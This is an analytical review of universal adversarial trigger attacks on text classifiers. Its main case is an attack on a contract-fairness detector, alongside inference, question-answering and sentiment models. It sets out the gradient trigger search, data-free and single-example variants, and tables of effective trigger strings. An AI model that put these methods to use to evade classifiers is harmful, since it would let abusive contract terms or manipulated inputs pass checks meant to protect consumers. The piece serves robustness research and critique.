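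The lists share no words and differ mostly in word frequency. LMI favours common words, and the first list is the everyday vocabulary of contracts. Many of its words also suggest what a clause is about. Payment and licences are not among the eight types of clause the annotators looked for, so sentences on those subjects tend to be fair by default. "Please" is typical of instructions to the user. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) quotes a fair clause from the collection that contains the request to "please check the latest rates" before making a call.

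The PMI words are probably rare ones that happen to occur only in fair clauses, and hundreds of words could easily tie for the top score. Xu and colleagues give no counts for their eight words and don't explain how they broke ties, so the PMI list may be a more or less arbitrary selection from the tied words. "Android" and "pc" seem to come from clauses about particular products. "Unreasonable" is an odd sign of fairness, and probably made the list because it happened to appear in a few fair clauses.

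### Counted words beside optimized ones

The table compares the counted words with triggers that Xu and colleagues found by a gradient search on the same victim model. The search uses the model's weights to pick words that work well together, and these optimized triggers come from the version that skips word fragments and special markers. The ranges cover insertion at the beginning, middle and end of the clause.

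| Words added to each unfair clause | What the builder needed | Unfair clauses still labelled unfair |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.1% |
| Eight top PMI words | Training data | about 76% |
| Eight top LMI words | Training data | about 60% |
| Three optimized words | Victim's weights and sample clauses | 58.4% to 62.9% |
| Five optimized words | Victim's weights and sample clauses | 37.1% to 48.1% |
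| Eight optimized words | Victim's weights and sample clauses | 13.9% to 22.6% |

Eight words from the LMI list are about as effective as three optimized words. Of every 80 unfair clauses that the detector would normally catch, the LMI string gets about 20 past it, the PMI string about 4, and the best string of eight optimized whole words 66. With only the LMI string, a company would still have three quarters of those clauses flagged, which is little benefit for filling a contract with gibberish. But the string takes almost no effort to make, and a company with many clauses might not need all of them to get through.

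The first row of the table seems to contain an error. Xu and colleagues give 80.1% both as the victim's F1 for unfair clauses and as its accuracy on them before any attack, but accuracy on unfair clauses alone is recall, not F1. They also give 97.7% for both measures on fair clauses. F1 and recall would be equal if the detector raised as many false alarms as it missed unfair clauses, but it looks as if someone copied the F1 scores into the wrong column. If both F1 scores come from the test set, they imply that the detector caught between 75% and 80% of the unfair clauses before the attack. The LMI words would then have lowered that share by 15 to 20 points, which is still a clear effect. If the detector caught only 75% to begin with, the PMI words would have had no effect.

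The optimized three-word triggers include "witness should testify" and "witness testified without", and several of the longer ones also mention testimony or admissible evidence. Xu and colleagues don't report how often such words occur in their contracts, but terms of service seldom contain much about witnesses. If "testify" is missing or nearly missing from the labelled clauses, counting words in them could not have found it. LEGAL-BERT probably learned these words from the legal text used in its pretraining, and the fine-tuned detector then happened to treat courtroom language as a sign of fairness. The most damaging words for this detector may therefore be ones that an attacker could not find in its labelled training data.

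The triggers that make fair clauses look unfair are quite different. Placing "not liable whenever" at the start of fair clauses cut the victim model's accuracy on them from 97.7% to 69.8%, and an eight-word string cut it to 9.0%. A five-word trigger begins "terminate our". Actual unfair clauses use similar language: "liable for" and "terminate your" were both among the word pairs that Lippi and colleagues found most distinguished unfair clauses from fair ones. Because unfair clauses share a vocabulary and fair ones vary widely, counting words might well work better for making fair clauses look unfair, but Xu and colleagues did not report trying it.

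### Would a reader notice?

Xu and colleagues also tested how easily people spot the inserted words. They recruited 19 people from their own circles, with a mix of ages, levels of English and legal experience. For each question, participants read four sentences from a contract and tried to identify the modified one. One question, the control, had no modified sentence. The team recorded whether the answers were right and how long they took, assuming that a more natural-sounding insertion takes longer to find. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate how natural a text sounded, but people differ a lot in what they mean by "natural".

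Optimized triggers that could contain word fragments or special markers were the easiest to spot. Participants found these triggers 19% faster and with 21% higher accuracy than triggers made without fragments or markers. Some said that apparent spelling mistakes stood out in a legal text. Longer triggers were easier to find than shorter ones, although response times showed no such trend.

The LMI string appeared only with all eight words together in the middle of a sentence. Participants found it harder to detect than the eight-token triggers that could contain fragments, and easier to detect than the ones that could not. Xu and colleagues describe LMI triggers as natural, which is true of each word but hardly of the whole string. LMI triggers fool the detector less often than the optimized whole-word triggers do, and people notice them more. Their one advantage is that they can be made without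 access to the victim model. The study had 19 participants and a single LMI question, so the exact order of how noticeable the triggers are could easily change in a larger study.

It's also unclear how much detectability matters. The participants knew they were looking for tampering, whereas most consumers accept terms unread and the lawyer looks only at clauses the detector has flagged. Even "ByteDance may information payment must provide" could go unnoticed for some time. The company would be in danger later if a judge or a journalist found the string and asked how it got there.

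### Does the experiment show a danger from leaks?

Xu and colleagues conclude that leaked training data are a potential threat, because the LMI words come from a simple analysis of the training data and work without access to the victim. Both reasons are correct, but the conclusion follows only if an attacker who lacked the data could not have done about as well. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compares an attack that uses the data with no attack. Testing the danger from leaks would require comparing that attack with one that doesn't use the data.

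The contracts in this case were available to researchers, so nothing leaked. Lippi and colleagues' paper gives a download address for the first 50, and Ruggeri and colleagues released the full 100 for research. Panarelli, in a thesis on the same task, describes a later release of 142 sets of terms as freely available. The project also runs a public web server where, according to the CLAUDETTE site, anyone can paste in terms of service and have them scanned. In 2018 the server ran the set of eight linear classifiers, which is not the model that Xu and colleagues attacked. But a company worried about that server could reword a clause and resubmit it until the warning disappeared, so it would have little need to count words in the training set.

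Using public data to stand in for private data is common and acceptable. At least three comparisons would show how useful the data were, but the study reports none of them.

The simplest control is a string of eight random words. Any string of stray words disrupts a sentence, and a detector trained on nine fair clauses for every unfair one might default to "fair" on unusual input. Some of the 20-point loss could come from the disruption alone. The PMI string happens to serve as a control for this, since it also has eight stray words. It lowered the victim's score by at most 4 points, so disruption probably doesn't explain much of the LMI string's effect. The comparison is imperfect because the PMI words are rare and the LMI words are common, and a network may be less sensitive to words it hardly saw during training.

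A second control is therefore needed, using eight words that are common in contracts but have no particular association with "fair". If these also brought the victim down to about 60%, word frequency would explain the drop, and an attacker could find such words in any collection of contracts, without needing labels.

The third control, which bears most directly on leaks, would use words counted in other labelled contracts. Xu and colleagues could have ranked the words in their development set and tried the top eight on the victim. That set contains 40 contracts that are not in the training set, and it has almost as many clauses as the training set and the same kind of labels. (The development clauses helped to choose the training settings, so they are not wholly independent of the victim, but the victim didn't learn its weights from them.) If these words did as much damage as the ones from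 the training set, keeping the training set secret would give very little protection, because an attacker could use any similar collection.

Some evidence suggests that other contracts would work fairly well. Lippi and colleagues describe the word pairs that mark unfair clauses as "quite general and widespread" across types of clause and types of service. Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues (2024), in *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages*, found that researchers can often avoid building a new labelled collection for each language. For instance, they can translate foreign contracts into English and run the English detector on them with no significant loss of performance. A detector that works on translated contracts from outside its training set must be relying on patterns that those contracts share with the training set.

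Such an attack may be harder to build for some datasets. Braun and Matthes (2024), in *AGB-DE*, tested several models on 3,764 clauses from German consumer contracts, and none achieved an F1 above 0.54 in identifying clauses that may be legally void. Their error analysis suggests that the models had trouble interpreting complex clauses. Where labels depend on such interpretation, an attacker would presumably learn less from simple word counts, whichever contracts the counts came from.

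The two word lists are a further reason for doubt. The PMI list contains the words that an outsider could not guess, such as "berlin" and "organiser", but these barely affected the victim. The words that worked included "payment", "license" and "information", which someone who had read a few contracts and knew the eight types of unfair clause might plausibly have guessed, though "must" and "person" are less obvious. Without the missing control, there is no way to tell how close a good guess would have come, but the leakage warning depends on the effective words being hard to guess, and most of them seem not to be.

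The study also covers only one dataset and one fine-tuned model, and two models trained on the same clauses can differ. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning LEGAL-BERT with slightly different settings on what appears to be the same split, since the numbers of clauses are identical. The resulting model's F1, averaged over the two classes, was 85%, compared with 88.9% for the 2022 victim. The effect of a given string could vary at least as much. A loss of 15 to 20 points on about 405 clauses is too large to be sampling luck, so the LMI words clearly affected the 2022 detector, but we can only guess how they would affect another one.

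### Since 2022

A brief search for replications published between 2023 and 2026 found none. Lee and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, cite the 2022 attack as evidence that these detectors are highly sensitive to changes in wording, but they don't repeat the claim about leaked data. The closest related experiment, in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* (2023), tested attacks on models that classify court cases. The attacks reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT to between 25% and 42% on three collections of cases, and ordinary BERT did a few points worse on each. This confirms that legal classifiers are fragile, but it doesn't measure what an attacker gains from seeing the training set.

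Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection*, tested seven large language models on detecting unfair clauses, each prompted in three ways. Fine-tuned classifiers still did better, according to the summary on their group's research page, the Language Technologies Lab's *Unfair Clause Detection*. Lee and colleagues got a similar result with Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model. Its average F1 was 53% with a plain question about fairness and 74% after an automatic search for better prompts. Their LEGAL-BERT scored 85%, and a linear classifier that uses weighted word counts scored 78%.

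Juttu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, given only instructions, caught about 90% of the unfair clauses, but only 29% of the clauses GPT-4o flagged and 43% of those o3-mini flagged were unfair. Their fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 89%, which isn't comparable with the prompted models' scores. BERT's data had equal numbers of fair and unfair clauses, while the prompted models' scores imply a test set with about one unfair clause in nine. Newer models have also overtaken the ones used in all these tests, so prompted models may have caught up with fine-tuned ones.

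If they do replace fine-tuned detectors, the word-counting attacker will have no training set of labelled clauses to steal and count, because a model that works from instructions alone doesn't use one. Words such as "payment" and "please" might still sway such a model because of its general training, but none of these papers tests that.

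## Where training-set words work as triggers and where they fail

The contract study attacked one detector with words from one collection. Researchers have tried counted words on other tasks, with results ranging from almost complete success to no success. The tests from before 2025 used small networks that few people would deploy today, but they are still the most direct evidence on when knowing the training set helps an attacker.

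### One word against an inference model

Counting worked best in natural language inference, where a model judges a hypothesis against a premise. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, the source of the "zoning tapping fiennes" trigger, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) added a single word to the start of every hypothesis in the SNLI test set. They attacked three neural networks that scored between 84.7% and 86.8% on the task. The Decomposable Attention model (DA), which compares the words of the two sentences with each other, matters most here.

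A search that used the gradients of two of the models found words such as "nobody". With that word in front, DA's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.46% to 0.15%, and the model classified 99.43% of them as contradictions. To check whether word counts would also identify the triggers, the team ranked every word in the SNLI hypotheses by its PMI with each label. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction. All ten of the contradiction triggers they list ranked above the 97th percentile, as did eight of the ten neutral triggers.

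A high percentile still leaves an attacker many words to choose from. In a vocabulary of 30,000 words, 900 are above the 97th percentile. In a more informative reverse test, Wallace and colleagues took words with very high PMI for contradiction, without any search, and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. DA's accuracy dropped to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". This was in effect a data-only attack, and it lowered accuracy nearly as much as the gradient search did.

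Some of that damage may reflect reasonable answers rather than errors. "No" in front of "a man is playing an instrument" can be read as a denial, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable answer. "Naked" adds a detail that the premise probably doesn't support. "Tv" is the clearest example of error, since it makes no sense there, and it did the most damage of the three.

SNLI is also an unusually good dataset for this kind of attack, given how strongly the crowd workers' habits tied certain words to labels.

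### Why no word produced entailment

Attacks on contradiction pairs mostly failed. The five best triggers lowered the three models' accuracy on those pairs by 8 to 19 points on average, compared with about 89 points for entailment pairs. DA normally labels 5.10% of contradiction pairs as entailment, but this share fell to 0.03% with "joyously" in front, and it also fell with each of the other four words. Nearly all the new errors were "neutral" labels, which would not help an attacker who wanted entailment.

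Wallace and colleagues suspect that the reason is word overlap. Inference models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise, as "a man plays a guitar" does for "a man plays a guitar on a stage". A universal trigger is the same for every pair, so it will usually be a word the premise lacks, which reduces the overlap. The task itself probably also makes entailment hard to trigger. Every part of an entailed hypothesis needs support in the premise, so an added word can spoil an entailment but can't supply missing support.

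Choosing words by their counts in the training set would not have avoided this. SNLI does contain words associated with entailment, and the one-word inputs that Gardner and colleagues tried even moved their networks further towards entailment than towards the other labels. But such associations seem to have little effect once the model has two whole sentences to compare. Of the ten words that the gradient search found for entailment, only five had a PMI above the 95th percentile, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd.

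There is newer evidence that models do rely on overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for surface patterns in MNLI, SNLI's successor, and tested whether trained models used them. For each pattern, they had a language model edit it out of an example without changing the correct label, and measured how far the victim model's probability for the associated label fell. Three of their ten patterns were forms of word overlap tied to entailment, and both models they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, depended on all three.

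Someone with the training set could discover the overlap pattern, but to exploit it they would have to write a different addition for each premise. A model can therefore depend on a real artifact without that artifact giving an attacker a universal trigger.

### Question answering

The same limit shows up in SQuAD, a dataset of questions that a model answers by marking a stretch of text in a given paragraph. Wallace and colleagues put a false answer in front of each paragraph, such as "new york" for every "where" question, and surrounded it with other words meant to make the model choose it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model marked exactly the false answer.

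To find words by counting, they computed the PMI between each question type and the four tokens on either side of the correct answer. "Because", for instance, had the highest PMI of any token before the answer to a "why" question. They then built 20 strings per question type from words drawn at random from the top ten. The table shows how often BiDAF, the model they used for the gradient search, gave the false answer.

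| Text in front of the paragraph | "Why" | "Who" | "When" | "Where" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer alone | 0.6% | 13.8% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| False answer among high-PMI words | 0.0% | 25.5% | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| False answer among optimized words | 31.6% | 48.3% | 44.0% | 46.7% |

The high-PMI words added almost nothing to the effect of the false answer, except on "who" questions. Even these figures overstate what the words could do for an attacker who had only the data. They are for the string that did best on average across five models, and such an attacker could not have known which of the 20 strings that was.

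One reason for the failure is that counts ignore word order. When the team shuffled the optimized words around the "why" answer, the success rate fell from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. For "where" questions, shuffling lowered the rate much less. Another reason is that a question contains clues to its real answer that a fixed string can't match. After the team cut each question down to its question word, BiDAF chose the false answer for every "who", "when" and "where" question and for 96% of the "why" questions. With the full question, the true answer had an advantage that no general association between "where" and its neighbours could cancel.

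Words chosen by counting worked somewhat better than optimized strings on models that the gradient search had not used. On QANet, one of these models, the high-PMI string for "where" questions succeeded 16.1% of the time, compared with 9.4% and 14.4% for two optimized strings. But QANet was among the five models whose results decided which string to report, so the difference may be weak evidence.

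### A zero for self-attention

In 2021, Li, Liu and colleagues tested high-PMI words on three kinds of sentiment classifier in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time. A CNN scans short runs of neighbouring words. A self-attention model computes its representation of each word from all the words in the text, and BERT and later language models build on this design. All three models were small, and the self-attention model had a single layer.

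The five words with the highest PMI had success rates of 0.1 to 0.2 on the LSTM, 0.1 to 0.5 on the CNN and 0 on the self-attention model. Li and colleagues suggest that self-attention protects a model from artifacts because it interprets each word in context. Yet LEGAL-BERT, which consists mostly of self-attention layers, lost about 20 points to the LMI string in the contract study. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrasting results.

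One obvious difference is the number of words. The contract study added eight, while this test apparently added one at a time. Length matters for optimized triggers. In the 2019 study, one word reduced a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. Nobody has published the same comparison for counted words on a self-attention model.

Training may also matter. Li and colleagues kept all pre-trained weights fixed, whereas fine-tuning changed LEGAL-BERT's weights, so it could have absorbed associations from the labelled clauses. Their other results also show that self-attention alone does not protect a model. Optimized three-word triggers succeeded on 43% of the film reviews when the self-attention model was trained only on the sentiment data. When it started from GloVe or FastText, two published sets of word vectors, the triggers succeeded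 on every review. With vectors from BERT, the rate was 16%. The team recommend checking their findings on large models.

The datasets also differ. An attack on the contract detector pushes clauses towards a label that nine tenths of its training examples have, which may be easier than pushing film reviews from one common label to another.

The best-supported explanation is that Li and colleagues ranked the words by plain PMI, which produces many ties at the top. They report that "appears" ranked 3,664th, although it occurred 11 times in the sentiment data and always with the target label. Every word above it must therefore have had the same maximum score. This means more than a fifth of the 17,356 words in the vocabulary tied for first place, and unless the team used a tie-breaking method they don't describe, their top five were chosen arbitrarily. Many of the tied words probably occurred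 only once or twice.

The contract study tested both rankings on the same detector, and the string of eight PMI words lowered its score by at most 4 points. Both experiments therefore indicate that plain PMI gives poor triggers for self-attention models. The 20-point loss came from LMI, which Li and colleagues did not try. PMI words did work in the SNLI attack, but Wallace and colleagues had first added 100 to the counts, which makes PMI behave more like LMI.

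On SNLI, LMI's preference for common words is a drawback. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks pairs of neighbouring words by how strongly they are associated with contradiction. Common function words fill most of the LMI list, and "nobody is" is the only explicit negation in its top 15. Taking the logarithm of the frequency term gives a better list, in which each of the top 15 pairs has at least an 85% chance of appearing in a contradiction. The lists were made to help repair the dataset, so the paper doesn't show which would make better triggers, and an attacker who has the data but can't test anything would have to guess.

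### Random words that someone had tested

The contract study had no random-word control. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) seems to supply one. Its appendix lists single "random" words that lower accuracy on SNLI from 0.91 to below 0.01. The paper appeared in May 2026, but its newest reference is from 2021 and it builds on the 2019 study's code, so the models are probably from that older generation.

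The team drew candidate words at random from the vocabulary, ran the model with those words in front of the input, and selected among them by the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. The reported triggers are therefore the result of a search that needs the victim model's scores. For example, three words drawn blindly would be unlikely to produce "pointless sooooo lifeless", one of the triggers for film reviews.

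The team also tried words they had picked by intuition, and when they tried two, they kept the better one. The table shows the share of SNLI pairs that kept their correct label.

| Correct label and intended label | No added word | Sampled word, chosen by testing | Word picked by intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment to contradiction | 91% | 0.6% ("sisters") | 5% ("Except") |
| Entailment to neutral | 91% | 0.2% ("zombie") | 20% ("spaghetti") |
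| Neutral to contradiction | 88% | 4% ("no") | 41% ("except") |
| Neutral to entailment | 88% | 10% ("rats") | 96% ("because") |
| Contradiction to neutral | 80% | 66% ("festival") | 90% ("spaghetti") |
| Contradiction to entailment | 80% | 67% ("talents") | 70% ("because") |

The sampled words bring accuracy below 1% only for entailment pairs. Contradiction pairs hold up about as well as they did in 2019.

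The intended labels in the first column may not be the ones the model gave, since the figures don't show which wrong label it gave. The gradient search in the same paper picked "mars" both for turning entailment into contradiction and for turning neutral into entailment. With "mars" in front, only 0.1% of entailment pairs kept that label, so the word probably produced "contradiction" in both cases.

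Sampling and testing turned up "sisters" and "zombie", which resemble triggers that Wallace and colleagues had already found. Those included "brothers" and "siblings" for neutral and "zombies" for contradiction, all with a PMI above the 98th percentile. An attacker can apparently find the same family of words by trying them on the model or by counting them in the training data. The sampled words are therefore not evidence that an attacker can do as well without knowing the training data as with it.

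The last column fits less well with the claim that training data are what help the attacker. "Spaghetti" has no obvious connection to inference, and the team tried at most one other word, yet it reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 20%. High-PMI words reduced it further in 2019, to between 1% and 4%, though that may have been on a different model. An attacker who only wants the model to misclassify entailment pairs can apparently achieve most of that drop with a guessed word.

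Guessing works less well for an attacker who needs a particular label. The team meant "because" to turn neutral pairs into entailment. Instead, it pushed the model towards "neutral", raising accuracy on those pairs from 88% to 96%. This was predictable from word counts in SNLI, where "because" is a known sign of neutrality.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also compared choosing trigger words by counting with guessing them, using film reviews. They took the three most frequent words in the negative training reviews, leaving out function words and words like "movie", and put them in front of positive reviews. They also put the three most frequent words from the positive training reviews, chosen the same way, in front of negative reviews.

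| Words in front of the review | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 89% |
| Most frequent words of the opposite class | 38% ("bad, much, characters") | 44% ("good, funny, comedy") |
| Words picked by intuition | 38% ("bad bad bad") | 47% ("positive positive") |
| Sampled words, chosen by testing | 11% | 20% |

Here the training set gave the attacker almost nothing that an English speaker would not have thought of. But raw frequency is a crude way to choose words from the data. "Much" and "characters" reveal little about a reviewer's opinion, and ranking words by LMI might have found better ones.

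Neither this paper nor the 2019 study reports the average effect of random words that nobody had tested first, which would be a proper control. The results do show that the training set's value to an attacker depends on the attacker's aim and on the task. That value is small when any disruption will do or when the effective words are obvious, and larger when the attacker needs a certain label and an outsider would not guess the words that produce it.

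### What newer models depend on

Many developers now fine-tune large language models as classifiers, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single token could control such a classifier. They added a date to the training texts of one class only, so that the date perfectly predicted that class.

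A model trained on unaltered data assigned 14,003 of 25,000 test texts to one class and 10,997 to the other. The team also trained a model on data in which dates marked the first class, then put one date into every test text. That model assigned 24,686 of the texts to the first class. When dates marked the second class instead, the model assigned 24,488 texts to the second.

This is poisoning, because the team wrote the artifact into the data themselves. A companion paper, *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, extends the warning to tokens that become tied to a label by accident, but these accidental ties are seldom as strong. Mateos Salles and colleagues checked four ordinary datasets, including film reviews and financial news, for words that nearly determine the label on their own. Among words that occur in at least 50 texts, they found few or none. An attacker who reads such a dataset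 won't find anything like the planted date. Several weaker words might still be enough in combination, as they were in the contracts.

The team conclude that larger models are no safer, but their evidence on this is mixed. In a heavier version of the attack, they added dates to half of the training reviews in one class, with the dates amounting to a tenth of the text. They then compared accuracy on test reviews from that class that contained dates with accuracy on reviews without dates. With the smallest LoRA setting, the gap was 20 points for a model with 22 million parameters and 1 point for Llama-3-8B (8 billion). But it was 12 points for a Mistral model with 24 billion, in a separate run.

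A small gap shows that the model can still classify reviews when the date is missing. It doesn't show what the model does when the date points to the wrong label, which is the case an attacker cares about. The figures for Llama therefore fit a robust model, but they also fit one that uses the review only when there is no date.

The best recent evidence on artifacts that nobody planted is the MNLI experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa, which has a similar design but more pre-training, did not use three signs of contradiction that BERT used. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten in the data. An attacker who had only the data would have ranked this combination high among the triggers to try. The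 results were the same in three training runs for each model.

More pre-training does not weaken every artifact. Ravuru and Srivastava also studied CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, in which mentions of certain groups of people are associated with the toxic label. Both models relied on these mentions, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of group and label was 56% for RoBERTa and 59% for BERT. Ranking single words by PMI would not have revealed this reliance, because the top ten were all insults, which anyone could have guessed without the data.

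On film reviews, their test found no dependence. They could test 13 words or patterns that were strongly tied to a sentiment, and removing them hardly changed BERT's probabilities. This doesn't rule out using counted words against a modern sentiment classifier, because an attacker would add words rather than remove them. A favourable review that loses "wonderful" usually has other praise left, but adding "wonderful" to a review with no praise might affect the model much more strongly.

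One recent line of work tests planted tokens on large models, and the other tests natural artifacts on BERT and RoBERTa, which are small and now old. Neither adds the high-LMI words of an unaltered dataset to the inputs of a classifier fine-tuned from a large language model, which is what a data-only attacker would do today.

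## Attacks that need the model

An attacker with full access to the victim classifier can calculate how any word in the vocabulary, or several words together, will affect its output, while someone who only counts words in the training set has to guess. On the contract detector, eight words found by calculation did about three times as much damage as eight chosen by counting. The calculated words came from a type of search that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019, and several later attacks build on it.

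### The gradient search

The attacker wants one string that works on average across many inputs. In slightly simplified notation, Wallace and colleagues state the problem as:

t* = argminₜ Eₓ[L(ỹ, f(t; x))]

Here x is an input, t is a trigger placed in front of it, f(t; x) is the classifier's output, and ỹ is the label the attacker wants. L is the loss, which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to ỹ. The loss is 3.0 when that probability is 5% and 0.1 when it is 90%. Eₓ is the average over inputs of the class under attack, such as positive film reviews, and this averaging makes the result a universal trigger.

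Trying every string is not feasible. A vocabulary of 17,000 words allows about five trillion strings of three words. Wallace and colleagues therefore improve a poor trigger step by step:

1. Choose a length and put placeholder words, such as "the the the", in front of every input in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each placeholder, averaged over the batch. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient shows how the loss would respond to small changes in those numbers.
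3. Use the gradient to estimate, for every word in the vocabulary, how much the loss would change if that word replaced the placeholder.
4. Run the model with the most promising candidates and keep those with the lowest actual loss. Beam search, which carries several partly built triggers forward instead of one, makes this step more thorough.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

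The estimate in the third step is a first-order approximation, (e_new − e_old) · g, where e_new and e_old are the embeddings of the new and old words and g is the averaged gradient. As an invented example, suppose embeddings have two entries, "the" is (0.1, 0.2) and the gradient is (−2, 1). A word at (0.6, 0.1) differs from "the" by (0.5, −0.1), so the estimated change in loss is −1.0 − 0.1 = −1.1. A word at (0.2, 0.9) gives −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, which would make the trigger worse. The attacker can score the whole vocabulary with one gradient, and the scoring takes less computation than running the model once.

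The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one, so the fourth step matters. Checking more candidates per position greatly improved an attack on a sentiment model, while wider beams hardly helped against classifiers. For film reviews, the team checked 20 candidates per position and carried only one trigger forward. Random restarts ended at different triggers with similar losses, so a model has many effective triggers, and blocking one of them does little to fix the problem.

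### Three words against a film review

The sentiment model under attack was an LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. Wallace and colleagues barred all words on a published sentiment list from the triggers, because the search would otherwise have returned strings like "amazing" for negative reviews. A real attacker could use these words, so the results probably understate what an attacker with full access to the model could do.

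The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

An attacker with full access to the model can also find strings that word counts would miss. A second sentiment model used ELMo, a pretrained language model that builds each word's representation from its characters, so the team could optimize single characters instead of choosing existing words. Adding "u^{b", which is very unlikely to occur in a film review, lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. In the question-answering attack, one string optimized for "who" questions contains "how", although "how" never occurs in the data among the four tokens before the answer to a "who" question. An attacker who ranked tokens by how often they appear near answers would have discarded "how".

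### Carrying a trigger to another model

A trigger built on one model often works on another, which is called transfer. For the inference attack, Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using the averaged gradients of DA and a second model, ESIM, then tested them on a third model. On entailment pairs, the five best triggers lowered the third model's accuracy from 90.88% to between 0.15% and 1.01%. The average drop was slightly larger than on the two models used in the search.

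The third model was closely related to the others, though. It was DA with ELMo embeddings, trained on the same data. Transfer was less consistent in question answering. The "where" string succeeded on 46.7% of questions with the model it was built on, but on only 5.9% with an ELMo-based model. Rebuilding the string using two copies of the first model with different random starting values raised success on the ELMo-based model to 30.7%. A trigger that works on several versions of a model apparently depends less on the quirks of one training run.

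An attacker can therefore sometimes use full access to one model in place of access to the model under attack. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the attacker could train the first model on similar data.

### The weights without the data

The gradient search as published in 2019 also needs sample inputs of the class under attack. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) remove that requirement in *MINIMAL*. They argue that earlier methods are unrealistic because they assume access to the training data, which companies usually keep private. This overstates the difference, since Wallace and colleagues searched on development examples rather than training data, and an attacker could easily collect film reviews. But a data-free attack would remove a real obstacle for classifiers whose inputs outsiders never see, such as a bank's internal reports.

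The attack has two stages. The first produces "class impressions", synthetic texts that the model assigns to a class with high confidence. The attacker starts with a row of "the"s and uses the same kind of gradient search to replace the words, making the whole text as typical of the class as possible. Different lengths and starting words give different texts. The second stage is the usual trigger search, with the synthetic texts in place of real inputs. Singla and colleagues used 300 synthetic texts for SST and 400 for SNLI. They say the original method used 900 and 9,000 real examples, respectively.

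The synthetic texts need not resemble real ones for triggers built on them to work on real inputs. For film reviews, they are strings of praise or abuse, such as "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". For SNLI, they are gibberish, such as a premise that begins "zucchini restrooms swimming golds". The table gives the best triggers from each kind of search. The victim model is an LSTM for SST and ESIM for SNLI.

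| Correct label and intended label | Accuracy before | Search on real inputs | Search on synthetic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive to negative | 93.6% | 9.6% ("worthless endurance useless") | 9.6% ("useless endurance useless") |
| SST, negative to positive | 80.3% | 7.9% ("kid-empowerment hickenlooper enjoyable") | 8.1% ("compassionately hickenlooper gaghan") |
| SNLI, entailment to neutral | 91% | 0.06% ("nobody") | 0.06% ("nobody") |
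| SNLI, neutral to contradiction | 88% | 12% ("spacecraft") | 12% ("spacecraft") |
| SNLI, contradiction to entailment | 79% | 64% ("expert") | 66% ("final") |

In two of the five rows, the searches found the same word. Where real inputs helped, the gain was at most two points. With or without data, contradiction pairs were as hard to turn into entailment as in 2019. The paper lists "nobody" as a trigger for "neutral", but accuracy doesn't show which wrong label ESIM gave, and in 2019 the same word had produced contradictions.

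The SST results can't be compared fairly with the 29.1% from 2019, though they look stronger. Singla and colleagues state that they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, but "useless", "worthless" and "enjoyable" appear in the triggers. Both searches benefited from these words, so their presence doesn't undermine the comparison between real and synthetic inputs.

The data-free triggers also transferred to other models, with exceptions. The two SST strings lowered an ELMo-based model's accuracy from about 86% to 32% on positive reviews and from about 87% to 35% on negative ones. On neutral pairs in SNLI, "orangutan" lowered ESIM's accuracy to 12% but DA's only from 80% to 75%. Someone who has the weights of one model but wants to attack another would need to test for such failures.

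Of the models attacked, ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, was the closest to current ones. The team had trained it to recognize paraphrases. Three-word triggers lowered its accuracy from 95% to 45% on one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% on the other. The paper's text gives drops of more than 70% for both classes, which these figures don't support. The team did not run the search with real inputs on this model, so it's unclear whether ALBERT is robust to such triggers or the synthetic texts were a poor substitute for real data.

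### One example and some noise

Li and colleagues' attack, from the same year, uses a single text from outside the class the attacker wants, instead of class impressions. The gradient for a single text can be unreliable, because a tiny change to the input may alter it sharply. At each step, they therefore add random noise to the text's embeddings to make ten slightly different copies, and combine the gradients. A second version replaces the noisy copies with ten points spaced evenly between zero and the original embeddings.

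Any text of the right class should work, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could write one by hand. This is plausible but untested, because their experiments used the first suitable example from the test set.

They compared their attack with the 2019 search on 36 combinations of model, embeddings and dataset. The 2019 search had some success on 33 of these, and on 31 of those 33, the better of the two single-text versions reached at least half the 2019 search's success rate. On SST, both methods gave the same results for the LSTM and the self-attention model without pretrained embeddings, 53% and 43% respectively. Of the 21 trigger words that the 2019 search found for SST models, 16 also appeared in the single-text triggers.

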